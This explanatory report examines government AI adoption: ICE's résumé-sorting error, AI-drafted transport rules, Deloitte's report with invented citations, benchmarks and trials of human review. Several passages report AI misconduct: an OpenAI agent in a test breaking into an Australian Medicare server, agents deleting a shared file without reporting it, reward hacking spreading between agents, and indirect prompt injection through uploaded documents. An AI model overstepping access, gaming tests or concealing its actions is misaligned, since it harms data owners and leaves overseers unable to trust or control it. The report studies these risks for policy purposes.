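In autumn 2025 the immigration agency ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits with police experience took a four-week online course. Everyone else had to attend an eight-week in-person course that included immigration law and firearms. ICE used an AI tool to sort the applicants into these two groups.

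The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relays an NBC News report based on two unnamed officials. They said the AI tool put anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" in the experienced group, including people who only hoped to become ICE officers. Checking a few dozen résumés by hand would probably have exposed the fault on the first day. ICE noticed it more than a month into the hiring drive and began to review the résumés manually.

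The two officials did not know how many recruits had missed the proper training, but thought those affected had probably received more training at their field offices. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, put the number at about 200 of 12,000 hires. According to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*, the department said all the affected recruits had since taken the full course and none had done enforcement work without suitable training. The officials also said the tool had classed most new applicants as experienced. That isn't necessarily a sign of error, because the department expected more than 85% of its new hires to be experienced officers.

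ICE adopted an AI tool to speed up hiring, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*. The tool may have saved little time. One official said ICE met its target only on paper, because it had to retrain the recruits the tool had placed incorrectly.

The tool may not have been generative AI, since a simple keyword search would make the same mistake. ICE's inventory lists a résumé screener that scores applicants using OpenAI's GPT-4, but FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) could not establish whether it was the same tool. The entry gives the screener's start date as January 2026 and lists its pre-deployment tests and impact assessment as unfinished. If ICE was already scoring real applicants, it had started using a hiring tool before finishing these tests, only months after the first error.

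### A draft rule in 20 minutes

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini model writing a regulation. At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained.

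In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. The presenter was not very worried about false statements in the drafts, expecting staff to catch them. Several employees objected that writing rules requires deep knowledge of the subject and of existing law, and one said their job would become proofreading. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

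The plan is risky but has not yet proved a failure. When ProPublica reported it, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not published. Speed also has value, since a safety rule that takes years leaves a known danger in place. Academics told ProPublica that a model could save time as a closely supervised research assistant.

A bad draft would still face White House review, public comment and the courts. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But to challenge a rule for improper use of AI, a person must first know that the agency used it. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't disclose which rules AI helped to write, and that readers may not be able to tell, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside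 Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies are also building AI tools to sort public comments. If such a tool misfiles an objection to an AI-written draft, the officials responsible may never read it.

Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. A senior technology official in the administration dismissed such talk as "posturing" by agencies that want to look like leaders in AI adoption. If the official is right, the wish to appear first was part of the pressure, much as the race explanation predicts. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

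### An assurance report with invented sources

Generative AI can also enter official work through a contractor. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte was to check whether the framework's software followed the law.

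The department assessed and approved one generative AI tool, for analysing the software's code. The known errors came from tasks for which it had not approved the use of AI. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that just before delivering the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to complete the citations and shorten the summary of a court case about Robodebt.

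The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published the resulting 237-page report in July 2025. The report cited two books that their supposed author confirmed did not exist, according to a journalist's enquiry in papers that DEWR (2025) released. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt's income averaging in 2017. Fortune (2025) reports that it contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, spotted the false references and alerted the press.

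Deloitte first said that its staff had reviewed the AI output and caught some of the errors. In an October letter, its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). By then the department had demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte also claimed that it had told the department what caused the errors, but the department disputed this, saying that nobody had mentioned AI.

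The department wrote that the false footnotes threatened the credibility of the whole review. Deloitte stood by its findings, and the footnotes don't prove that its analysis of the code was wrong, but most readers can check a footnote far more easily than an analysis of code. Deloitte's list of changes to the report included a new disclosure of the approved tool but no disclosure of the tools that had caused the errors. The released letters mention no deadline or order to hurry.

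### Ways around the purchase review

Agencies usually scrutinise a system when they buy it, but officials can start using a general-purpose model without a purchase that anyone would think to review.

One reason is price. In 2025 Google and other technology companies agreed to offer US agencies discounted tools through the General Services Administration, as Rogelberg reports. Purchasing rules tend to require more scrutiny as the price rises, so a nearly free tool may receive very little, although its mistakes can harm claimants as much as an expensive tool's. A low price also lets use grow quickly. The Pentagon's technology chief said the number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. A review of the tools could not have covered everything that so many people might ask them to do.

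Employees also bring in AI tools themselves. Salahuddin and colleagues call this "shadow AI" and cite a survey by the security firm UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved tools, though the survey was not limited to civil servants. They argue that the defined duties of IT, security, legal and purchasing teams don't cover a caseworker's use of a chatbot. An official alternative can help because the agency can keep records of how staff use it. Gizmodo reports that Homeland Security built its own chatbot after employees had experimented with ChatGPT and Claude. Even so, at least one ICE agent used ChatGPT to compile a report on the use of force from very little information, and the report was full of inconsistencies.

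An agency can also start using a model without signing a new contract. For example, a supplier may add an assistant to its office software in a routine update. Microsoft sells Copilot, the source of West Midlands Police's invented football match, as part of its office products. At the VA, Lavingia needed no new purchase because the department already had access to OpenAI's models. Someone buying a model to help with paperwork would not have tested whether it could decide which hospital contracts to cancel. An old contract may also not give an agency the right to demand tests, as GAO found at the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

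### Targets, outputs and an agent nobody sent

In these office cases, people either gave the model a poor target or failed to catch its wrong answers. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 is a clearer example of a model behaving in a way its operators did not intend. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The agent broke into a Medicare statistics service and gained enough access to write files to its server, according to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI's agents also accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education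 website*.

No agency had deployed these agents. But OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Australian break-in, and a benefits office with far less expertise might take longer to notice an agent misusing the office's records.

| Case | Source of the misalignment | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | Poor target, plus wrong values | Contract staff reading the instructions; comparing 50 values with the public database |
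| ICE recruits | Wrong rule if staff told the tool to look for "officer", otherwise wrong outputs | Reading a sample of the résumés |
| Transportation rules | Poor target, if speed replaces reasoned decisions; no published error yet | Comparing AI drafts with finished rules on the same subjects |
| Australian report | Wrong outputs that reviewers missed | Looking up every reference |
| OpenAI's agent (not a government deployment) | Unintended behaviour | Tighter limits on access; closer monitoring |

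Most of these checks would have taken a few hours or days. The agent is the exception, because a sample of test questions might not have included one that led it to break into a server.

### What incident reports leave out

Failures make news more readily than routine successes, though officials do publicise some successes. Rogelberg notes that the Pentagon's technology chief said AI had cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, but the chief gave no measure of the report's quality. There is also no count of total uses, so it is almost impossible to estimate the error rate from a handful of known failures. If each of the Pentagon's 1.5 million users asked one question per working day, they would ask about 30 million a month.

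The known cases are also unusually easy for outsiders to check. Rudge could look up the references in a public report, and ProPublica could read Lavingia's code. Outsiders have no similar way to find a false sentence in an internal briefing, so the press probably finds invented references much more often than it finds bad advice to a minister.

The role of haste is also often inferred. A launch can closely follow an order to hurry even if the order didn't cause anyone to skip a test. The evidence is strongest at the VA, where a 30-day order was in force and the tool's developer blamed a lack of time. A model did the first sort there in place of a person, based on the first few pages, though people still made the final decisions. At the Transportation Department, leaders set targets for speed, but there is no record yet of anyone skipping a check to meet them.

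The most direct admission came from a whistleblower, who said that ICE had reduced its scrutiny of recruits to hire them faster, choosing "to be more convenient rather than thorough", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This claim concerned ICE's hiring drive, not its AI tool, and ICE replied that it diligently applies the vetting rules. The pressure at ICE came from a hiring target, and at the VA from a spending review. Of the agencies in these cases, only the Transportation Department had a leader who boasted of being first with AI.

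## Experiments on AI models and on the people who check them

Controlled tests, unlike incident reports, can measure how often a fault occurs. Several tests in late 2026 found very large differences between models that a purchasing officer might think are similar. Experiments on people give some idea of how many of the resulting errors officials would catch.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published a record of its results online on 1 December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

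OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too wide to be due to chance.

The supplier's name is a poor guide to how often a model will cheat, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Models also rank differently on different hazards. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A benefits office would have to worry about both hazards, because an applicant could hide instructions in an uploaded letter.

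Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't entirely independent of them. Models could cheat more often in real use than in these tests, because they are increasingly able to distinguish the two.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, measures what a model does when it doesn't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the "hallucination rate" as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. Each model now answers 3,000 private questions once, without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

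Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's test, had a rate of 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Suppose a benefits office's chatbot gets 1,000 questions a day and doesn't know the answer to 100 of them. If it gives false answers to 4% of those 100, four people a day are misinformed, compared with 59 people if the rate is 59%. Some of those 59 may miss a deadline or fail to claim money they are owed.

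A model that seldom guesses isn't automatically the better choice, since it may also know less. The firm's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so its October figures imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon is the best of the three models and Opus is slightly better than Argon. If the harm is twice the good, Opus falls well behind both. Argon becomes the best only when the harm is about four times the good. An office that helps staff find old memos and one that tells widows what benefits they can claim could therefore reasonably choose different models.

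These rates don't predict how often a model would mislead claimants, because an agency would normally give it the benefit rules to look up. That should leave far fewer questions it lacks the information to answer. But the rules never cover everything, and the test shows how differently models behave when information is missing.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Both firms tested models working alone, but agencies increasingly plan to use several agents on the same work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined what happens when agents can see what other agents have done, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code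 just to pass the test, which their instructions forbade.

Most of the detailed experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. After seeing a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Adding one sentence to the instructions made agents cheat much more often, even without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. A manager might write something similar into an agent's instructions without thinking about its effect, such as that the office counts an application as finished once it leaves the queue.

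Adding a second AI system as a reviewer may not stop agents from cheating. In Vaid's study, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. One possible remedy is to keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read, though the study did not test this directly. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. One cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one agent posted a warning and 2 when there were two warnings.

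Results again differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. However, Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

The 94% figure is weak evidence of what would happen in a benefits office, because all the tasks involved programming, every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

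### What an agency can learn from the rankings

No model is best on every measure, so an agency has to decide which fault would hurt its claimants most, and decide again at each update. When GPT-6 Astra didn't know the answer, it guessed 50% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed 59% of the time. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts when answering questions about software. Both new models scored higher overall than the ones they replaced. A department that can install the latest release within 30 days, as the Pentagon memo requires, could get a more capable model that is worse at what a particular office most needs.

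None of these tests used real government casework, and commercial benchmarks may not cover it either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they deliberately left government out of their benchmark because they wanted to cover the fields where the most advanced models will matter most, including finance and law.

The test closest to office paperwork is part of the Decision Index, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) collected 1,500 private documents such as résumés, receipts and invoices. A model must make decisions and extract facts from each document, and it gets credit for a document only if all 15 of its answers are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of single answers right would complete about 86% of the documents without a mistake, and one that gets 95% right would complete about 46%. The same arithmetic was behind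 the dispute over whether the VA's accuracy was 94% or 83%. Another part of the index checks whether a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, which would matter to two claimants who describe the same situation differently.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task closer to an agency's own work. It gave them all the information needed to calculate 51 simplified American tax returns, and the best models of mid-2025 got fewer than a third exactly right. The models misread tax tables, miscalculated amounts and misjudged who was eligible for a credit. Today's models are much stronger, so the score is out of date, but these mistakes are still worth checking for. A benefits office could build a similar test from its own closed cases.

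### What people do with a machine's advice

Agencies usually rely on an official to catch whatever the tests miss. The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The best-known experiments on automation bias in public administration did not find it.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that could cast doubt on it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, the second, with 904 people, or the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

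The null result comes from large samples, but it shows only that the label "algorithm" did not make people more likely to follow advice. The comparison would not reveal whether people accept too much bad advice from both sources. Participants also made only one hypothetical decision, whereas a caseworker who has seen a tool get the last 300 cases right has a reason to stop checking closely.

The second experiment did find *selective adherence*, meaning that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as officials forget the scandal.

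Other experiments have measured whether people decide better with a machine's help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Working together tended to improve results where people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. Few of these experiments involved officials, but the pattern suggests a reviewer is most useful when she has information the system lacks.

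Many of the experiments with language models have used other professionals. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants business problems, including one chosen because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get it wrong. Consultants working without the model solved that problem 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those who used it. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the difficulty probably remains, because a persuasive wrong answer from a newer model should be at least as hard to spot.

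### Ten minutes or one

The value of a review also depends on how long it lasts. As a hypothetical example, a system might decide 200 cases a day and get 10 wrong.

| Time per case | Staff hours a day | Errors caught | Errors that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 33 | 6 | 4 |
| One minute | 3.3 | 2 | 8 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A manager looking for savings would notice that the quick review takes 1.7 hours of work for each error it catches, while the thorough one takes 5.6. Extending the review from one minute to ten catches four more errors and takes 30 more hours, or 7.5 hours per additional error. That is a lot of time to spend on a misspelt name, but it is worth spending if the error would stop a family's rent money, since an appeal could easily take more than a day of official time, quite apart from the harm to the family.

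The two kinds of review look identical on paper because an official has approved every decision in both cases. A rule that requires only "human oversight" would permit either.

Now suppose that the agency doubles its use of the system to 400 cases a day and cuts its reviewers from five to one. At the same error rate, the system makes 20 errors a day. The remaining reviewer has about 6.7 hours, or one minute per case, and catches 4 of them. The number of wrong decisions that reach claimants rises from 4 a day to 16, although the official procedure hasn't changed. The Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable" made clear that such cuts are a real prospect.

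The reviewer could use the same 6.7 hours better. If she picked 40 cases at random and spent ten minutes on each, she would catch only about one error a day, but within a month she would know roughly how often the system fails and whether its mistakes have a common cause. Fixing a common cause could remove more errors than checking cases one by one. If the system could instead identify the 40 most doubtful cases, and these contained half of the errors, she would catch 6 a day, more than by glancing at every case.

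This is another reason to care how often a model guesses. If a model leaves uncertain cases unanswered, reviewers can see which ones need their attention, but if it guesses, its errors are mixed in with correct answers and worded just as confidently. An agency with few reviewers therefore benefits more from a model like Gemini 4 Argon, provided it has enough staff to handle the cases the model leaves unanswered.

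When the system makes fewer errors, reviewers have to spend more time to find each one. If the imaginary system got only one case in 200 wrong and reviewers still caught 60% of errors, the thorough review would take about 55 hours for each error caught. Reviewers might also catch a smaller share of the errors. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later research found that the effect largely disappeared when people could go back and correct a hasty answer. Reading a case file is a very different task, but an official who has approved 150 correct decisions in a row may well become careless about the next one. If errors became rare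 enough, an agency would protect claimants better by moving the reviewers to appeals.

### From the laboratory to the office

Some of the most encouraging evidence on human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

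Unlike many reviewers, these staff could form their own view of the risk, because they had information from the call and could look up the family's records. They could also overrule the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. HMRC's temporary staff and the Robodebt officials who approved averaged incomes had much less information to work with.

Laboratory experiments can understate or overstate how well officials catch a system's errors. Volunteers lack an official's training and have no colleague to ask, which should make them worse at spotting errors. But they know that someone is studying their decisions, usually have no queue waiting, and don't need to explain to a manager why they overruled an expensive system. Experimenters also often plant many more errors than a good system would make, which keeps people alert. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold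 in a live office. The findings about which conditions help reviewers are a safer guide, since people added most when they had knowledge of their own, both in the pooled experiments and in Allegheny County.

Green (2022) is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks the policies can even do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier to justify a faulty system and shifts the blame to the official who approved its output. He wants agencies to show that a system is appropriate and that the planned oversight works before they use the system.

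Staff in Allegheny County did catch errors, which contradicts the strongest version of his argument. This doesn't weaken his proposal, because an agency can't know in advance whether its own reviewers will do as well. It could find out with little effort by adding some cases with known errors to their normal workload and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes those cases before anyone acts on them. With 50 planted errors, it could easily tell reviewers who catch 60% from reviewers who catch 20%. It should repeat the test after every staff cut, because results from reviewers who had ten minutes per case don't show how well they would do with one minute.

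## Trials, surveys and the cost of waiting

The case for adopting AI quickly starts with the people who wait during each extra week of testing or review. The VA's average wait for a benefit decision had fallen from 141 days to 81 by April 2026. A veteran owed $1,500 a month would be short about $7,000 after 141 days and about $4,000 after 81. Even if back pay later covers the whole sum, she may have borrowed to pay the rent in the meantime. Software may account for only part of the drop, but if AI can take 60 days off a wait like hers, spending a year perfecting it does real harm to the people waiting.

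Delay can also cause a case to lapse. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes an internal control office that handles disciplinary cases in the health department of Brazil's Federal District. In August 2023, the office received a batch of cases that had piled up in another section and were about to pass the legal time limit. Staff completed 69 rulings that month, some on their days off, and none of the batch lapsed. With a slightly larger backlog or a less willing team, some cases would probably have lapsed, regardless of what the accused employees had done.

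Supporters of rapid adoption can add that the existing process has risks too. Tired clerks make mistakes, and a US agency must write an impact assessment for a high-impact AI tool but not for the delays the tool would reduce. Staff learn what a tool is good for mainly by using it. Many already use chatbots without permission, so an agency that waits may still face the risks of AI but have no records of how staff use it.

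All of this depends on AI saving time without making the work worse. Most of the evidence from government offices comes from users' own reports.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

In the largest trial, which ran in Britain from October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, and says 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

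The 26-minute figure is based on self-reports, not timed work. In a survey near the end of the trial, participants chose a range for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 participants answered. If the rest saved nothing, which is surely too pessimistic, the overall average would be about nine minutes.

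The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improves on this design by adding a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without, then adjusted for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, the department had no figures from before the trial, and both groups estimated their own time. The trial covered only central office staff, not the Jobcentre staff who deal with claimants, so the estimate does not measure how long anyone waits for a decision.

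Programmers reported saving more time, 56 minutes a day, in a three-month trial of AI tools that help write software, which Markson (2025) covers in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. According to the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial*, organisations assigned about 1,900 licences, people activated roughly 1,270 of them, and the main analysis used 424 survey responses. People who never activated a licence, or who tried the tool once and gave up, had little reason to fill in the survey.

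### Timing the work

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same cross-government trial but studied it more closely. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts then corrected the results by counting time as lost if staff threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was there. This changed the average result for generating an image from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of half an hour. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

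The diarists recorded 1,424 uses, or just under one per person per working day. Microsoft's usage figures show 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day over the whole pilot. One task can easily take several actions, so the typical licence holder probably used Copilot for fewer tasks than the diarists did.

The department also observed six staff with Copilot and five without as they did short set tasks. An analyst who did not know which staff had Copilot scored the results out of five.

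| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for these averages to be reliable, and today's models are much better at spreadsheets than those of 2024. In the last row, diarists believed that Copilot saved them more than half an hour on data analysis, even after the correction, but the people under observation took longer with it and made more errors. If users can be wrong about whether a tool saves time, even a large survey can't settle whether it does.

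The Department for Business and Trade did not find robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. The evaluators say that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it. The result therefore doesn't show that Copilot doesn't work, though newspapers could easily report it that way. Time savings may also not shorten queues, even when staff use the time well, since some users spent it on strategic work and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

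### Trials with a control group

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing enthusiasts with everyone else. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) is one of the few run inside a public body. In it, 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland did a document task and a data task. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. They concluded that generative AI can significantly boost performance, but not under all conditions.

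A trial in Los Angeles measured accuracy, which matters more to families claiming benefits than minutes saved on email. Caseworkers at non-profit groups there help people apply for benefits such as Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and SNAP, which helps them buy food. The rules are set out in dense manuals. The technology company Nava built a chatbot that searches approved sources and cites them, and 125 caseworkers took part in a randomised trial using realistic but hypothetical questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that seeing the chatbot's answers raised their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases.

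In a 14-week pilot with real clients, however, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. A trial that gives people an answer can't show whether they would have looked for it themselves. Nava also has an interest in its product's success, though random assignment leaves much less room for that to bias the result than a customer survey would.

Caseworkers still matter when agencies use AI to answer benefits questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on their own with 459 questions about SNAP. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at about 77%, which Vals AI considers well short of what a model would need to answer such questions unsupervised. At that rate, nearly one question in four would get a wrong answer, though newer models may do better.

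Another randomised trial, published in 2026, shows how misleading results can be without a control group. Examiners used an AI system for fact-finding on real past cases. They rated it highly, and their work looked much better than the historical record, but in the controlled comparison the system improved neither quality nor efficiency.

### Two Brazilian offices, before and after

Gomes has no control group, but unlike the British surveys, he has data from a government computer system that records when each case arrives and leaves. He gave staff a 20-hour course and set up free versions of commercial models with the relevant laws loaded. Staff removed names and case numbers before using the models, and a person reviewed every draft.

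At the health department's control office, average processing time fell from 17.92 days in 2023 to 14.66 in 2024. By the end of that year no case had waited more than ten days for someone to pick it up. At an office in the economic development department, the average halved from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 256 to 336.

These times were measured, and halving a wait is a large effect. But the first office also handled about 10% fewer cases in its AI year, 1,581 instead of 1,752, which would shorten the queue even without a chatbot. The second office's output of technical reports rose 85%, from 66 to 122, but the year before had been weak, and compared with 2023 the rise is nearer 50%. Gomes managed both offices, taught the course, and signed the official report on the first. He acknowledges that new management and reorganised paperwork came in at the same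 time as the AI, and that he can't separate their effects.

The timestamps also don't show whether the decisions were right. Both offices kept full human review, and the first reported no problems with AI. That is reassuring about how Gomes ran them, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions, since nobody appears to have blind-marked a sample from each year.

Even so, the offices got these results with free tools, a short course and a reviewer for every document. If even half of the reported gains are real, they suggest that an agency can work faster without dropping its checks.

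### From minutes to £45 billion

Ministers used the 26-minute figure to support the government's push to save £45 billion through digital reform. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* mentions the trial alongside that push.

Time savings are hard to turn into budget savings or better services. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes free up about one working day in total, but it is spread across all of them. Their department can't cut a salary unless it reorganises the work, and the public benefits only if the team handles more cases or handles them better. The £45 billion figure covers the digitisation of public services in general, not only AI.

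In June 2025 an MP asked why that month's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, had left the figure out. The Treasury minister Darren Jones replied that the figure was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). That description is fair, and departments cannot plan to spend such an estimate as if it were money.

A year later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sharply criticised the figure. *Rewiring the state* (2026), its report, lists hype as one of four barriers to digital government, along with outdated systems, dependence on a few suppliers and reliance on foreign technology. The committee thinks optimistic projections confuse and demoralise civil servants, and encourage them to believe that "over-optimism, rather than achievement and honesty, will be rewarded".

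This bears on the second step of the claim, that talk of an AI race changes what officials gain and lose. An official who believes such talk has a reason to report only a pilot's good results. The committee wants digital reform to succeed and complains that the government has no measurable plan for it, so it would not recommend going slower.

### Forethought's argument for starting now

The harm from waiting may go beyond today's queues. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in April 2025 that slow adoption could leave the US government unable to cope with advanced AI. Some of her argument's four premises are stronger than others.

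The first is that government lags behind business. Vaintrob pointed out that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. This was a reasonable picture then, but federal agencies, including the Pentagon, have since expanded their use of AI quickly. The remaining lag is probably in what she calls deeper integration, where an agency changes how it makes decisions or delivers a service, which takes more than giving everyone a chatbot.

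Vaintrob also expects the gap to widen, because scarce talent, old computers and slow purchasing will persist, while companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better. A constant delay also matters more if progress speeds up. If the ability of the best models doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, an agency two years behind trails by 3 points after two years and by 12 after four. She allows that the gap might not widen if progress stalls, if the government takes more control of AI development, or if adoption becomes a top national priority, which has arguably happened.

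Her third premise is that a government this far behind can't do its job. Events will move too fast for officials working by hand, regulators won't be able to tell what AI companies are doing, and agencies without expertise will depend on the firms they are supposed to oversee. This is persuasive for a handful of bodies, and Vaintrob names several, including the standards institute, the cybersecurity agency and the office that enforces export controls. It is hard to see how speeding up a housing office would help with these problems. Adoption could also deepen the dependence she fears, a risk she acknowledges, because an agency that runs on one company's model will find it awkward to confront that company.

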